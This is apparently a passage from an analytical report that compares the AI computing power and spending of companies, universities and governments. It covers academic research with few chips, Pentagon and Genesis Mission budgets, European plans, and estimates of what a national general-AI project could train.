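This is probably generous. The 11-fold figure makes each Blackwell chip worth about four H100s, but on 16-bit numbers it is worth nearer two and a half, which would stretch the run to about 55 years. The same method gives times for other machines:

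| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for a run the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s, typical for one academic | about 1.2 | 32,000 years |
| Stony Brook University's NVwulf, first phase | about 24 | 1,650 years |
| Empire AI Beta | 720–1,140 | 35–55 years |
| Empire AI's $500 million, all spent at New Carlisle's prices | 10,000 | 4 years |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 10 days |

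NVwulf has 24 H200 chips, according to South Shore Press' *Stony Brook launches new supercomputer cluster aimed at advancing artificial intelligence research*. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The table assumes that every machine is used for nothing else and that large clusters are as efficient as small ones. Real clusters become less efficient as they grow, so Colossus 2 would need more than ten days.

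Beta will certainly be used for other work too. SUNY, the state university system, quoted a New York legislator as saying that more than 300 projects were waiting to use Empire AI. If 300 projects shared Beta equally, each would get slightly less than one chip.

Beta could train an older model like GPT-4 in roughly one and a half to two years, based on outside estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Buying 35 machines like Beta would cost $1.4 billion, and a few American universities have endowments many times that size. But donors restrict much of the endowment money, and it would be hard to persuade every other department to give up its share for a single model. Empire AI expects its next machine, Gamma, in the first half of 2028, by which time frontier runs will probably be far larger than Grok 4's.

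### What universities do well with few chips

Universities can still change how frontier models work, because testing a good idea may take only a small experiment. For example, in 2022 researchers mainly at Stanford published FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the operation language models use to compare each piece of a text with the other pieces. Standard software wrote the huge table of comparisons to a chip's main memory and then read it back, which was slow. FlashAttention gets the same answer by working through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, and companies soon adopted it.

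Companies have important ideas too. Researchers mostly at Google invented the transformer, a network design built around attention. If a university publishes a method that doubles what every chip can do, a company with a million chips gains far more computing power than a laboratory with four.

Academics can also train small models from scratch, which is more practical than many of them assume. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, originally trained its billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues tested nearly 3,000 combinations of hardware and settings and estimated that four A100 GPUs could do the same training in 18 days, compared with 41 days using ordinary settings. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days on eight A100s, which is longer than most academics can keep them.

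Small models are good for finding out why a method works, since a researcher can change one thing at a time. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. Researchers first credited its success to the way it contrasts right and wrong captions, but about three years later, controlled experiments by Google researchers suggested that this mattered less than they had thought. More academic experiments might have shown this sooner.

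Universities are also well placed to criticise models they have no stake in selling. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, researchers studied what it had learned, and by 2021 about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS were about BERT or a related model. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academics will lose this role as companies keep their best models private. Open-weight models help, and Meta's Llama models appeared most often in Hao and colleagues' papers. But a flaw found in an open model may not exist in a stronger private one.

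Trained people are probably the hardest university contribution to replace. If talent limits AI projects more often than compute does, as respondents to CSET's survey thought, companies depend on universities for the scarcer resource. But universities have little power over who builds general AI, because their graduates can work for whoever has the chips. Giving academics more chips may not keep them at universities, since most of those CSET surveyed didn't name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

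### Do more chips bring more citations?

Universities might have a better chance than their chip counts suggest if compute mattered little to the quality of research. Chen and colleagues compared the GPUs reported in each paper with the citations it later received. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported computing capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards.

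Having more chips did help somewhat. About 14.5% of the best-equipped papers were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences such as publication year, venue and topic, papers with ten times as much computing capacity ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. But capacity explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citations between papers. The link was clearer when Hao and colleagues measured total computing speed than when they counted chips.

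Neither study can show that compute caused the extra citations, since well-equipped groups also tend to have famous names and good connections. Citations are also a poor guide to who could build general AI, because a paper that introduces a popular test or dataset may collect thousands of them even if the team behind it can't train a large model.

The narrow range of hardware is an even bigger problem. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. We can infer almost nothing about the difference between eight GPUs and 100,000 from a comparison of two and eight, and the companies that use 100,000 rarely submit their best models to conferences. The findings are encouraging for an academic who wants to do influential research, but they hardly weaken the premise that companies have the compute needed for general AI.

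### The Allen Institute's OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI fits that premise less well, because it is a non-profit that trains capable language models from scratch. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in Seattle in 2014. It publishes the weights of its OLMo models along with their training data and code, which most companies keep secret even when they release a model's weights. Outsiders can therefore check whether a model's answer was already in its training data.

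The largest of its OLMo 3 models, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on roughly 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4 used more than 400 times as much compute as OLMo 3. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the leading companies reached OLMo 3's level of compute nearly four years before Grok 4. The gap in ability is smaller, because OLMo 3 benefits from years of better methods and data. It competes well with open-weight models of a similar size but was well behind the best private models of its time. The later stages of its training also used answers written by companies' models, so its results depend partly on compute that others paid for.

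NSF is giving $75 million and Nvidia $77 million in new funding to a project led by the institute to build open models for science. If all $152 million were spent on hardware at New Carlisle's prices, it would buy about 3,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 13 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Nvidia, which sells the chips, is providing slightly more than half of the new money for this public alternative to company AI.

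Unlike OpenAI, the Allen Institute has stayed a non-profit and accepted a smaller scale. It could still reach general AI some years after the leaders if methods keep improving and companies keep publishing some of them. It would need either a remarkable discovery or a patron with tens of billions of dollars to get there first.

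## Government and military AI budgets compared with company spending

Apart from companies, governments are almost the only funders with tens of billions of dollars to spend on computing. The US Department of Defense asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, about twice what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on lasting assets in 2026. But most of the department's budget pays for people, fuel, ships and missiles, and the AI share is small and hard to measure.

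### What the US government has spent so far

Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Grants made up $15.9 billion and ordinary contracts $3.9 billion. The remaining $650 million went through "other transaction agreements", which let agencies avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. The total for 2024 alone was about $5.9 billion.

Most of the 2024 money came from civilian agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services, which funds medical research, and NSF each gave about 40% of the grants. The Department of Defense dominated the contracts, but all agencies' contracts totaled only $810 million. Defense contracts and grants together came to about $700 million, or 12% of the year's total.

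Stanford HAI seems to define AI grants broadly. Its percentages imply that NSF gave about $1.9 billion in AI grants in 2024, three times the $636 million that NSF planned to spend on AI that year. A grant to a biologist who uses a neural network to sort microscope images might count in the larger total but not in the smaller one. Very little of this money could buy a machine for training frontier models. The median grant was $304,000, enough for six H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's prices.

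A second count covers only contracts but runs to March 2026. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a report for the Brookings Institution think tank, lists 1,743 new AI contracts since September 2023. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them, or about $2.8 billion a year. The most the contracts allow agencies to spend is $91.8 billion, of which defence accounts for 98.9%.

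Agencies had committed less than 8% of what they might eventually pay. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, so an agency can sign one with a very high ceiling and then order very little. The study's headline figure, a 20-fold rise in potential value since the previous count, mostly measures how much agencies have authorized themselves to buy.

### What a keyword search misses

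Denford and colleagues searched a commercial database for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. This method is simple and easy to repeat, but it misses contracts described only as "machine learning" or "autonomous navigation". It also leaves out grants, the wages of government researchers, and general cloud computing contracts that agencies use for AI.

The search can also overcount, because it includes the full value of a large logistics contract that mentions AI once, even if AI is a minor part of the work. Yearly obligations rose about sevenfold from the previous count, which covered January 2022 to September 2023, but some of that growth may come from officials writing "AI" where they would once have written "analytics".

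Classified work is the most serious omission from public contract records, because readers might worry about a secret military project. The government does publish its total intelligence spending each year, which was about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024. If a quarter of that had gone to AI, which seems like a lot, it would have been about $27 billion, or a ninth of what the four companies spent on lasting assets in 2024.

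A very large cluster would also be hard to keep secret. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, gives the power needs of a server with eight H100s as 10,200 watts. A million H100s would need about 1.3 gigawatts, more than a fifth of New York City's average electricity use. Other customers of the companies supplying the chips and power would probably notice. Smaller classified projects almost certainly exist, and they could do important military work without being near the frontier.

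### The Pentagon's request for 2027

The Pentagon split its 2027 request into $1.1 trillion of regular funding and $350 billion of one-time funding. It hoped to get the one-time money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. (The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of $1.5 trillion because it includes defence spending by other departments.)

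Nearly all the money with an AI label was in the one-time part. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy:

| Item | Request, $ billion | Could it help build general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against drones | 53.6 | Hardly |
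| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Yes, if used for training large models |
| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | 2.4 | Unknown, because the details are classified |
| Projects to speed up the use of AI | 0.5 | Very little |

The drone money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and buys autonomous weapons. Another $1 billion from the regular budget brought the group's request to $54.6 billion. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million it had received in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

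Only a small part of the $54.6 billion would pay for AI development. The biggest item, $16.9 billion, is for buying drones and other unmanned vehicles. Another $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites against enemy drones, $13.5 billion would pay for supplying drone forces in the field, and $4.3 billion would train and support drone operators. Another $4.5 billion would pay for software that lets drones work together. This is AI development, but a program that coordinates a swarm of small aircraft doesn't need to do anything else. The department also describes the drone money as a multi-year investment, so the total covers more than one year of spending.

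The $46 billion is much more relevant. The Pentagon has bought its AI chips in separate batches for separate users, which it calls "fiscally unsustainable". It proposed shared, government-owned infrastructure instead, including regional computing centres in the United States and abroad and small containerised computing units for use in the field. The regional centres would support what the budget overview calls "a strategic training core". The overview doesn't explain the phrase, but the wording suggests that the Pentagon wants to train large models of its own, or at least have the option.

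DefenseScoop, a news site that covers military technology, reported a $29.5 billion request for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and AI supercomputers. This request is probably part of the $46 billion, because the two are described so similarly. In that case, adding the two figures would count the same machines twice.

At New Carlisle's prices, $46 billion would buy about 920,000 H100-equivalents, close to the million that an outsider might need to compete at the frontier. With that many, the Pentagon would have had slightly fewer than Meta's AI laboratory and far more than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025.

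The Pentagon would almost certainly have got less computing power for its money than a company would. Secure buildings, overseas sites and computers that can survive in a container near a battlefield all cost more than their ordinary equivalents. Chips spread over many sites are also harder to use for one large training run. Some of the money would have gone to facilities that contractors own and operate.

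The machines would also have taken time to arrive, and companies would have kept adding their own in the meantime. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon is rushing to use commercial AI models for battle management and intelligence, so it might have used many of the new chips to run models that companies had trained. Still, the infrastructure would at least have given the Pentagon the hardware for a serious attempt at general AI, which no public budget has yet paid for.

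### What Congress did with the request

Congress never took up the $350 billion the Pentagon sought through reconciliation. In the spring it prepared a reconciliation bill worth about $72 billion for immigration enforcement and a White House ballroom, according to Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026). The Pentagon's money then depended on another reconciliation bill.

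By June, senior Republicans who handle spending bills had discouraged that idea, according to Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. The White House had just ordered the government to adopt AI faster, but Lackey points out that its $87.6 billion emergency request that month included no dedicated money for AI software. He works for a company that sells such software to the military, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission is easy to check.

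The regular budget moved slowly. In June the House spending committee approved its defence bill by 34 votes to 27, with added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). By August, three of the four defence committees in Congress had approved versions close to the $1.1 trillion request, and none had included the $350 billion. McDougall (2026) describes the changes in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*.

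Congress then passed a stopgap law that froze Pentagon spending at existing levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). Agencies usually can't start new programmes under such a law, which is a problem for an office seeking to grow 240-fold.

Pentagon officials had begun to lower their expectations by September. Jules Hurst, the department's comptroller, said in Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026) that the department might ask to move some priorities into the regular budget, which would mean cutting other things or putting them off until 2028. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the drone programme, worried that the programme would lose momentum if it didn't get "something".

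The November midterm elections made reconciliation even less likely. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a bill was probably no longer an option. The presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion, less than the regular request alone.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide a small part of the drone money. According to the committee's *Defense, 2027*, the bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget, including $3 billion for the autonomy group. With the $1 billion already in the regular request, the group would get about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

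The same bill can fund at most about a fifth of the $46 billion infrastructure request for AI data centres, and it may fund none of it. Munitions contracts, missile defence, F-35 fighters and the autonomy group appear to account for about $59 billion of the $69 billion the committee moved, which leaves at most about $10 billion for everything else.

The Senate Appropriations Committee also objects to one-time money in principle. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the Pentagon had obligated only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it, and argues that long-term programmes need steady yearly budgets. This argument is mainly about missiles, but it applies even better to AI chips, which need regular replacement, electricity and engineers.

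Hurst told reporters that the Pentagon had put fast-changing technology in the one-time request because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money. This flexibility could help, since a laboratory that can wait for the next generation of chips may well get more computing power per dollar. But the laboratory has to get the money first, and by early December Congress had passed neither a full-year defence budget nor the reconciliation bill.

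### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, is the American programme that sounds most like a national project. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Stanford HAI notes that its supporters compare it in ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train models and run AI agents on them.

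A president can't appropriate money by executive order, so the Genesis Mission depends on what Congress grants the Department of Energy and what companies contribute. Its purpose is also narrower than building general AI. A model that predicts how a fusion plasma behaves would be a success even if it could do nothing else.

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each Blackwell is worth about two and a half H100s, Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its peak speed with no other users, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. It would be far larger than any university machine but only a sixth the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The department is counting on companies to help pay for Solstice.

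The Energy Department is a more plausible builder of general AI than the drone programme, though it gets far less attention in debates about military AI. Its laboratories have experience running large computers and keeping secrets, since some of them design nuclear weapons. They would still need money for experiments and people who have trained frontier models, most of whom work for companies.

### Europe and Britain

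The European Union plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the euro figure to EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026, according to Xinhua. At New Carlisle's prices, that money would buy 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 100,000 per site.

The planned funding for Europe's AI computing centres is similar in size to the Pentagon's data-centre request, but it is a less reliable guide to government spending because private investors should supply much of the money. The centres would also rent computing to companies and researchers across Europe. The seven countries competing to host a centre will probably not agree to devote all of the centres to a single model. If they did, Europe would have the hardware for a serious attempt at general AI, a few years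 after the American companies.

European governments have spent much less than this so far. Stanford HAI counted about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 across the European countries it tracked. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, including $454 million in 2024, and Germany came next with $505 million over the whole period. These figures could be too low because they leave out grants, or too high because they are partly based on the maximum values of long-term agreements.

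Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. It would need about seven years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The British government wants to expand its public AI computing twenty-fold by 2030. Twenty Isambards would equal about 110,000 H100s, which would greatly help British scientists but is less than a tenth of what SpaceXAI has in Memphis now.

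### Putting the figures side by side

Depending on the government figure, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 can look modest or overwhelming. The ratios here use $730 billion, the middle of the companies' range:

| Government figure | Amount | What kind of money | Company spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US Department of Defense request, 2027 | $1.45 trillion | Request | 0.5 |
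| US AI contract ceilings, September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion | Most that agencies could pay | 8 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 | $54.6 billion | Request, mostly for drones | 13 |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, 2027 | $46 billion | Request | 16 |
| European gigafactories | about $35 billion | Plan, partly private money | 21 |
| US AI contracts and grants, 2024 | $5.9 billion | Obligations | 124 |
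| US AI contracts, yearly average | $2.8 billion | Obligations | 260 |

Neither the 8 nor the 260 is a fair comparison, though the first could be used to argue that governments are nearly keeping up with companies and the second that they have given up.

The ratio of 260 compares the companies' planned spending for 2026 with the government's average yearly contract obligations over a period that begins in 2023, when the companies were spending far less. The companies spent an average of about $330 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. Comparing that amount with the same government average cuts the ratio by more than half, to nearly 120.

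Comparing different periods can also make government spending look larger relative to private investment. Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of American public investment over 12 years with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone, which is 14 times as much. The 2025 private figure is nearly 50 times the public figure for 2024 alone. Private investment also differs from capital expenditure because it includes money that investors put into AI developers, which may then pay it to a cloud company as rent.

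The Pentagon has requested far more than it is likely to receive, so for now the $46 billion is only evidence of what some officials want.

The companies also look bigger because Amazon and the others, though American, build data centres and find customers around the world, while each government figure covers one country or region. Adding European contracts, worth about $1.25 billion in 2024, would bring the public total to roughly $7.1 billion. Including other governments, especially China's, would raise it further.

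Governments also spend their AI budgets on different things than companies do. Denford and colleagues found that 98% of the value of contracts whose winner's type of business was known fell into two categories, professional services and information. These cover work such as consulting and software, and include few data centres. Some of the money is counted in both government and company spending, because agencies rent AI computing from cloud companies such as Amazon.

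Finally, perhaps a quarter of the companies' spending isn't for AI. If the same was true in 2024, they spent about $184 billion on AI that year, compared with $7.1 billion of American and European public money, a ratio of about 26. If all their capital expenditure is counted as AI spending and compared with American public money alone, the ratio is about 42. The fairest estimate for 2024 is therefore that the companies spent 25 to 45 times as much. The gap was wider for machines that could train a frontier model, because most of the public money went to research grants.

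The gap has probably grown since. The companies' spending will have roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, while American public AI spending grew by only about a fifth between 2023 and 2024. Defence contracts are growing faster, but from a low base. Even if Congress had granted the full $46 billion for AI infrastructure, the companies would be spending about 12 times as much on AI in 2026.

### Who owns the machines

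Counting supercomputers avoids most of these accounting problems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published by Epoch AI, covers about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The most powerful public-sector machine, El Capitan at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing power of the largest company machine, xAI's original Colossus.

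The study covers only about 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, because neither companies nor governments announce everything they have. Chinese machines, both public and private, are especially hard to count. The study's 80% figure for the companies' share is a rough estimate, but the true share would be below half only if companies publicised their machines much more fully than governments do.

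Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% or so was divided among SpaceXAI, smaller cloud companies, Chinese industry, and every university and government in the world. El Capitan, a government supercomputer, has only about 3% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

The public sector looks stronger when measured by its number of machines, but this measure counts a modest research cluster the same as El Capitan and includes some clusters that belong partly to companies. Stanford HAI, also using data from Epoch AI, counts 210 large AI clusters with full or partial public ownership by the end of 2025. China has 85 of them, Europe and Central Asia 44 (up from three in 2018), and North America 41.

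Governments can use more computing power than they own. Many private clusters are open to public agencies through ordinary cloud services, so a defence ministry can rent a large number of chips without buying any. But it would compete with customers who have already signed contracts worth $1.8 trillion.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Governments have paid for larger projects than any of these AI programmes. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project, at its peak, cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Spending on NASA peaked at about 0.8% of GDP during the Apollo programme, although some of that paid for other space work.

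The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its $1.07 trillion defence bill at 3.22% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $33 trillion. The same shares today would be:

- Manhattan Project: 0.4% × $33.3 trillion ≈ $133 billion a year
- Apollo: 0.8% × $33.3 trillion ≈ $266 billion a year
- The four companies in 2026: $730 billion ÷ $33.3 trillion ≈ 2.2%

The companies are therefore spending nearly three times Apollo's peak share and more than five times the Manhattan Project's. Counting only the roughly $550 billion that probably goes to AI, their share is about 1.7%, or twice Apollo's. Both figures slightly overstate the companies' share relative to the older projects, because some of the companies' spending is outside the United States. Unlike Apollo, the companies also expect to earn the money back from customers.

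The comparison shows that the US government could afford to compete with the companies, though it is often used to show how far ahead they are. If the government spent the same share of GDP as it did on Apollo, about a quarter of what it already spends on defence, it could buy about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in a year at New Carlisle's prices. That is more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together were using at the end of 2025. An order that large would drive up chip prices, and many of the chips would have to come out of the companies' supply, so the government would get fewer than 5.3 million. It would still have enough for a serious attempt to build general AI.

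## The case for and against a government project to build general AI

By early December 2026, no government was publicly funding a project to build general AI, although people had been urging the United States to start one for at least two years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its 32 recommendations. The commission advises Congress on China, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

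The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than a state laboratory. It didn't say how much Congress should spend. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill certain government orders before anyone else's. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist's response, calls the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The commission's summary does describe a Chinese drive for self-sufficiency in chips and AI, but this is much less than a crash programme to build general AI.

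In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He didn't think the government would have to literally nationalise the laboratories. They might form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing does.

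Other people want a civilian project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. European countries have agreed on something a little like it. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with initial funding of over €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research non-profit Forethought, is more ambitious. It includes a draft treaty for countries to build general AI together, and tentatively judges the idea feasible and desirable.

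### What has happened since

President Trump's order for the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

The work itself is more modest. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, says the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, puts one large funding call at $293 million. If all of that money were split evenly among the 297 projects, each would get about $1 million, enough for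 20 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's prices.

Companies have promised the Genesis Mission about eight times the amount of that call. In October 2026, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they get scientists used to the companies' products. In the 1940s, by contrast, the government paid companies.

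Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, since his window runs to 2028. He was broadly right about company spending. He expected models trained on clusters worth more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, and Colossus 2 would already cost about $75 billion at New Carlisle's prices. He looks less right about the government. The closest thing to initial funding for the government project he predicted is the Pentagon's $46 billion infrastructure request, which Congress has not granted.

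Two years of inaction is weak evidence, though. Aschenbrenner points out that officials did very little after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, and that the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after the warning. The commission's recommendation was about two years old in December 2026.

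### Epoch AI's estimate of what a project could train

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated the largest training run an American national project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They also assumed plenty of political support, so their estimate reflects physical limits, not what Congress would do.

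They took Apollo's share, then worth $244 billion a year, and supposed that the government would spend it for three years. A fifth of the money would go on things other than hardware. An H100 gave about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar, and they let that improve by 30% a year. The run would last 100 days at 40% of peak speed, with 8-bit numbers doubling the speed:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (244 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

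Berg and Ho then checked whether enough chips would exist. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to the United States, which implied about $230 billion of hardware a year, and estimated that this would provide 27 million H100-equivalents. They calculated that a 100-day run on those chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That seems a bit high, because the speed and number format in their first calculation would give 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is reasonable under either estimate. It is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 400 times that of Grok 4's.

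Electricity was the obvious obstacle. Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Power stations of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could concentrate it in one place. Berg and Ho estimated that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips. They also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of others, to get equipment sooner and divert electricity from existing plants.

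The 7.4-gigawatt estimate is probably too low. Twenty-seven million actual H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts before cooling. Berg and Ho reasonably reduce this by assuming that chips become 40% more efficient every year. But they also seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws 40% of its peak power, whereas real chips use a lot of electricity even while waiting for data. Without that assumption, the estimate rises to more than 18 gigawatts. At Stargate's planned cost of about $57 billion per gigawatt, the government project's $732 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts. Both figures exceed the new gas generation that Berg and Ho were relying on.

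The case for a government project has other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, might push the government into a national project while cutting off its chip supply. Developers also scale up in stages, doing test runs to find problems before they commit to a big one. More money would not eliminate all the time this takes.

### The same estimate at the end of 2026

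Company spending has since overtaken the budget that Berg and Ho imagined. The four large cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, almost exactly what the estimate allowed for three years. About $550 billion of that probably goes to AI, which is still more than twice the estimate's yearly sum.

An Apollo-sized budget would now be about $266 billion a year. Added to the companies' AI spending, it would raise the total by nearly half. The companies' capital expenditure grew by 84% in a year, and at that rate they would add as much themselves in about eight months. If chip factories couldn't fill the extra orders, the government would mostly be bidding against the companies for the same chips.

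Pooling existing chips would help more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. Berg and Ho similarly estimated that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which they considered equivalent to about a year of progress.

If the five developers' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, they would have about 30 million H100-equivalents by late September 2027, the latest a 100-day run could start and still finish that year. A run on all of them would reach roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So the estimate from 2025 still looks physically possible, even without the government buying any more chips.

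However, the developers would have to stop using those chips for anything else. OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve customers, so ChatGPT and its main rivals would go offline for more than three months and lose the revenue that helps pay for the chips. The chips are also in many places, and software written for Nvidia's chips would have to be adapted to run on Google's or Amazon's. A project that took half the compute and left the rest for customers could do a training run of at most about 10²⁹ FLOP. That would still be about four times the size of the largest run in late 2027, if runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's size.

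The government could also get electricity to data centres faster by shortening the permit process, opening federal land to them and putting them first in the queue for turbines and transformers. But it could do nearly all of this for the companies without a project of its own, so faster electricity is a better argument for helping them than for starting a government project.

### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

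If the US government hadn't paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, no American company would have. General AI is in almost the opposite position. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the main researchers, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector. The potential commercial value is also enormous, although the $14 quadrillion estimate he cites is hard to take seriously.

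The B-29, which dropped the atomic bombs, may be a better comparison. Aschenbrenner notes that it cost more to develop than the Manhattan Project did. Boeing built it for the government, went on to build jet bombers, and then used the technology in the 707, a successful airliner. A national AI project might work similarly, with companies doing the engineering and later selling civilian versions. But Boeing needed the military to pay first, while OpenAI and Anthropic already have civilian customers.

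The Manhattan Project shows that a government can move quickly once it believes a weapon is possible and an enemy may get it first. American leaders have not reached that point with general AI. They disagree about how close it is, and many can already use the best models through an ordinary subscription.

### Reasons to build it

Most calls for a government project begin with military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of months could decide a war. A government that shared this view would have good reason to want to control the development of AI.

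Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024 that nuclear weapons are a misleading example. Armed forces can't fight without electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies make most of these, and the military is often not their largest customer. Governments protect the last few steps, such as the design of a stealth bomber, and leave most of the supply chain open. Tabarrok expects AI to be similar, because a general model needs a lot of additional tools and secret information before it becomes useful in war.

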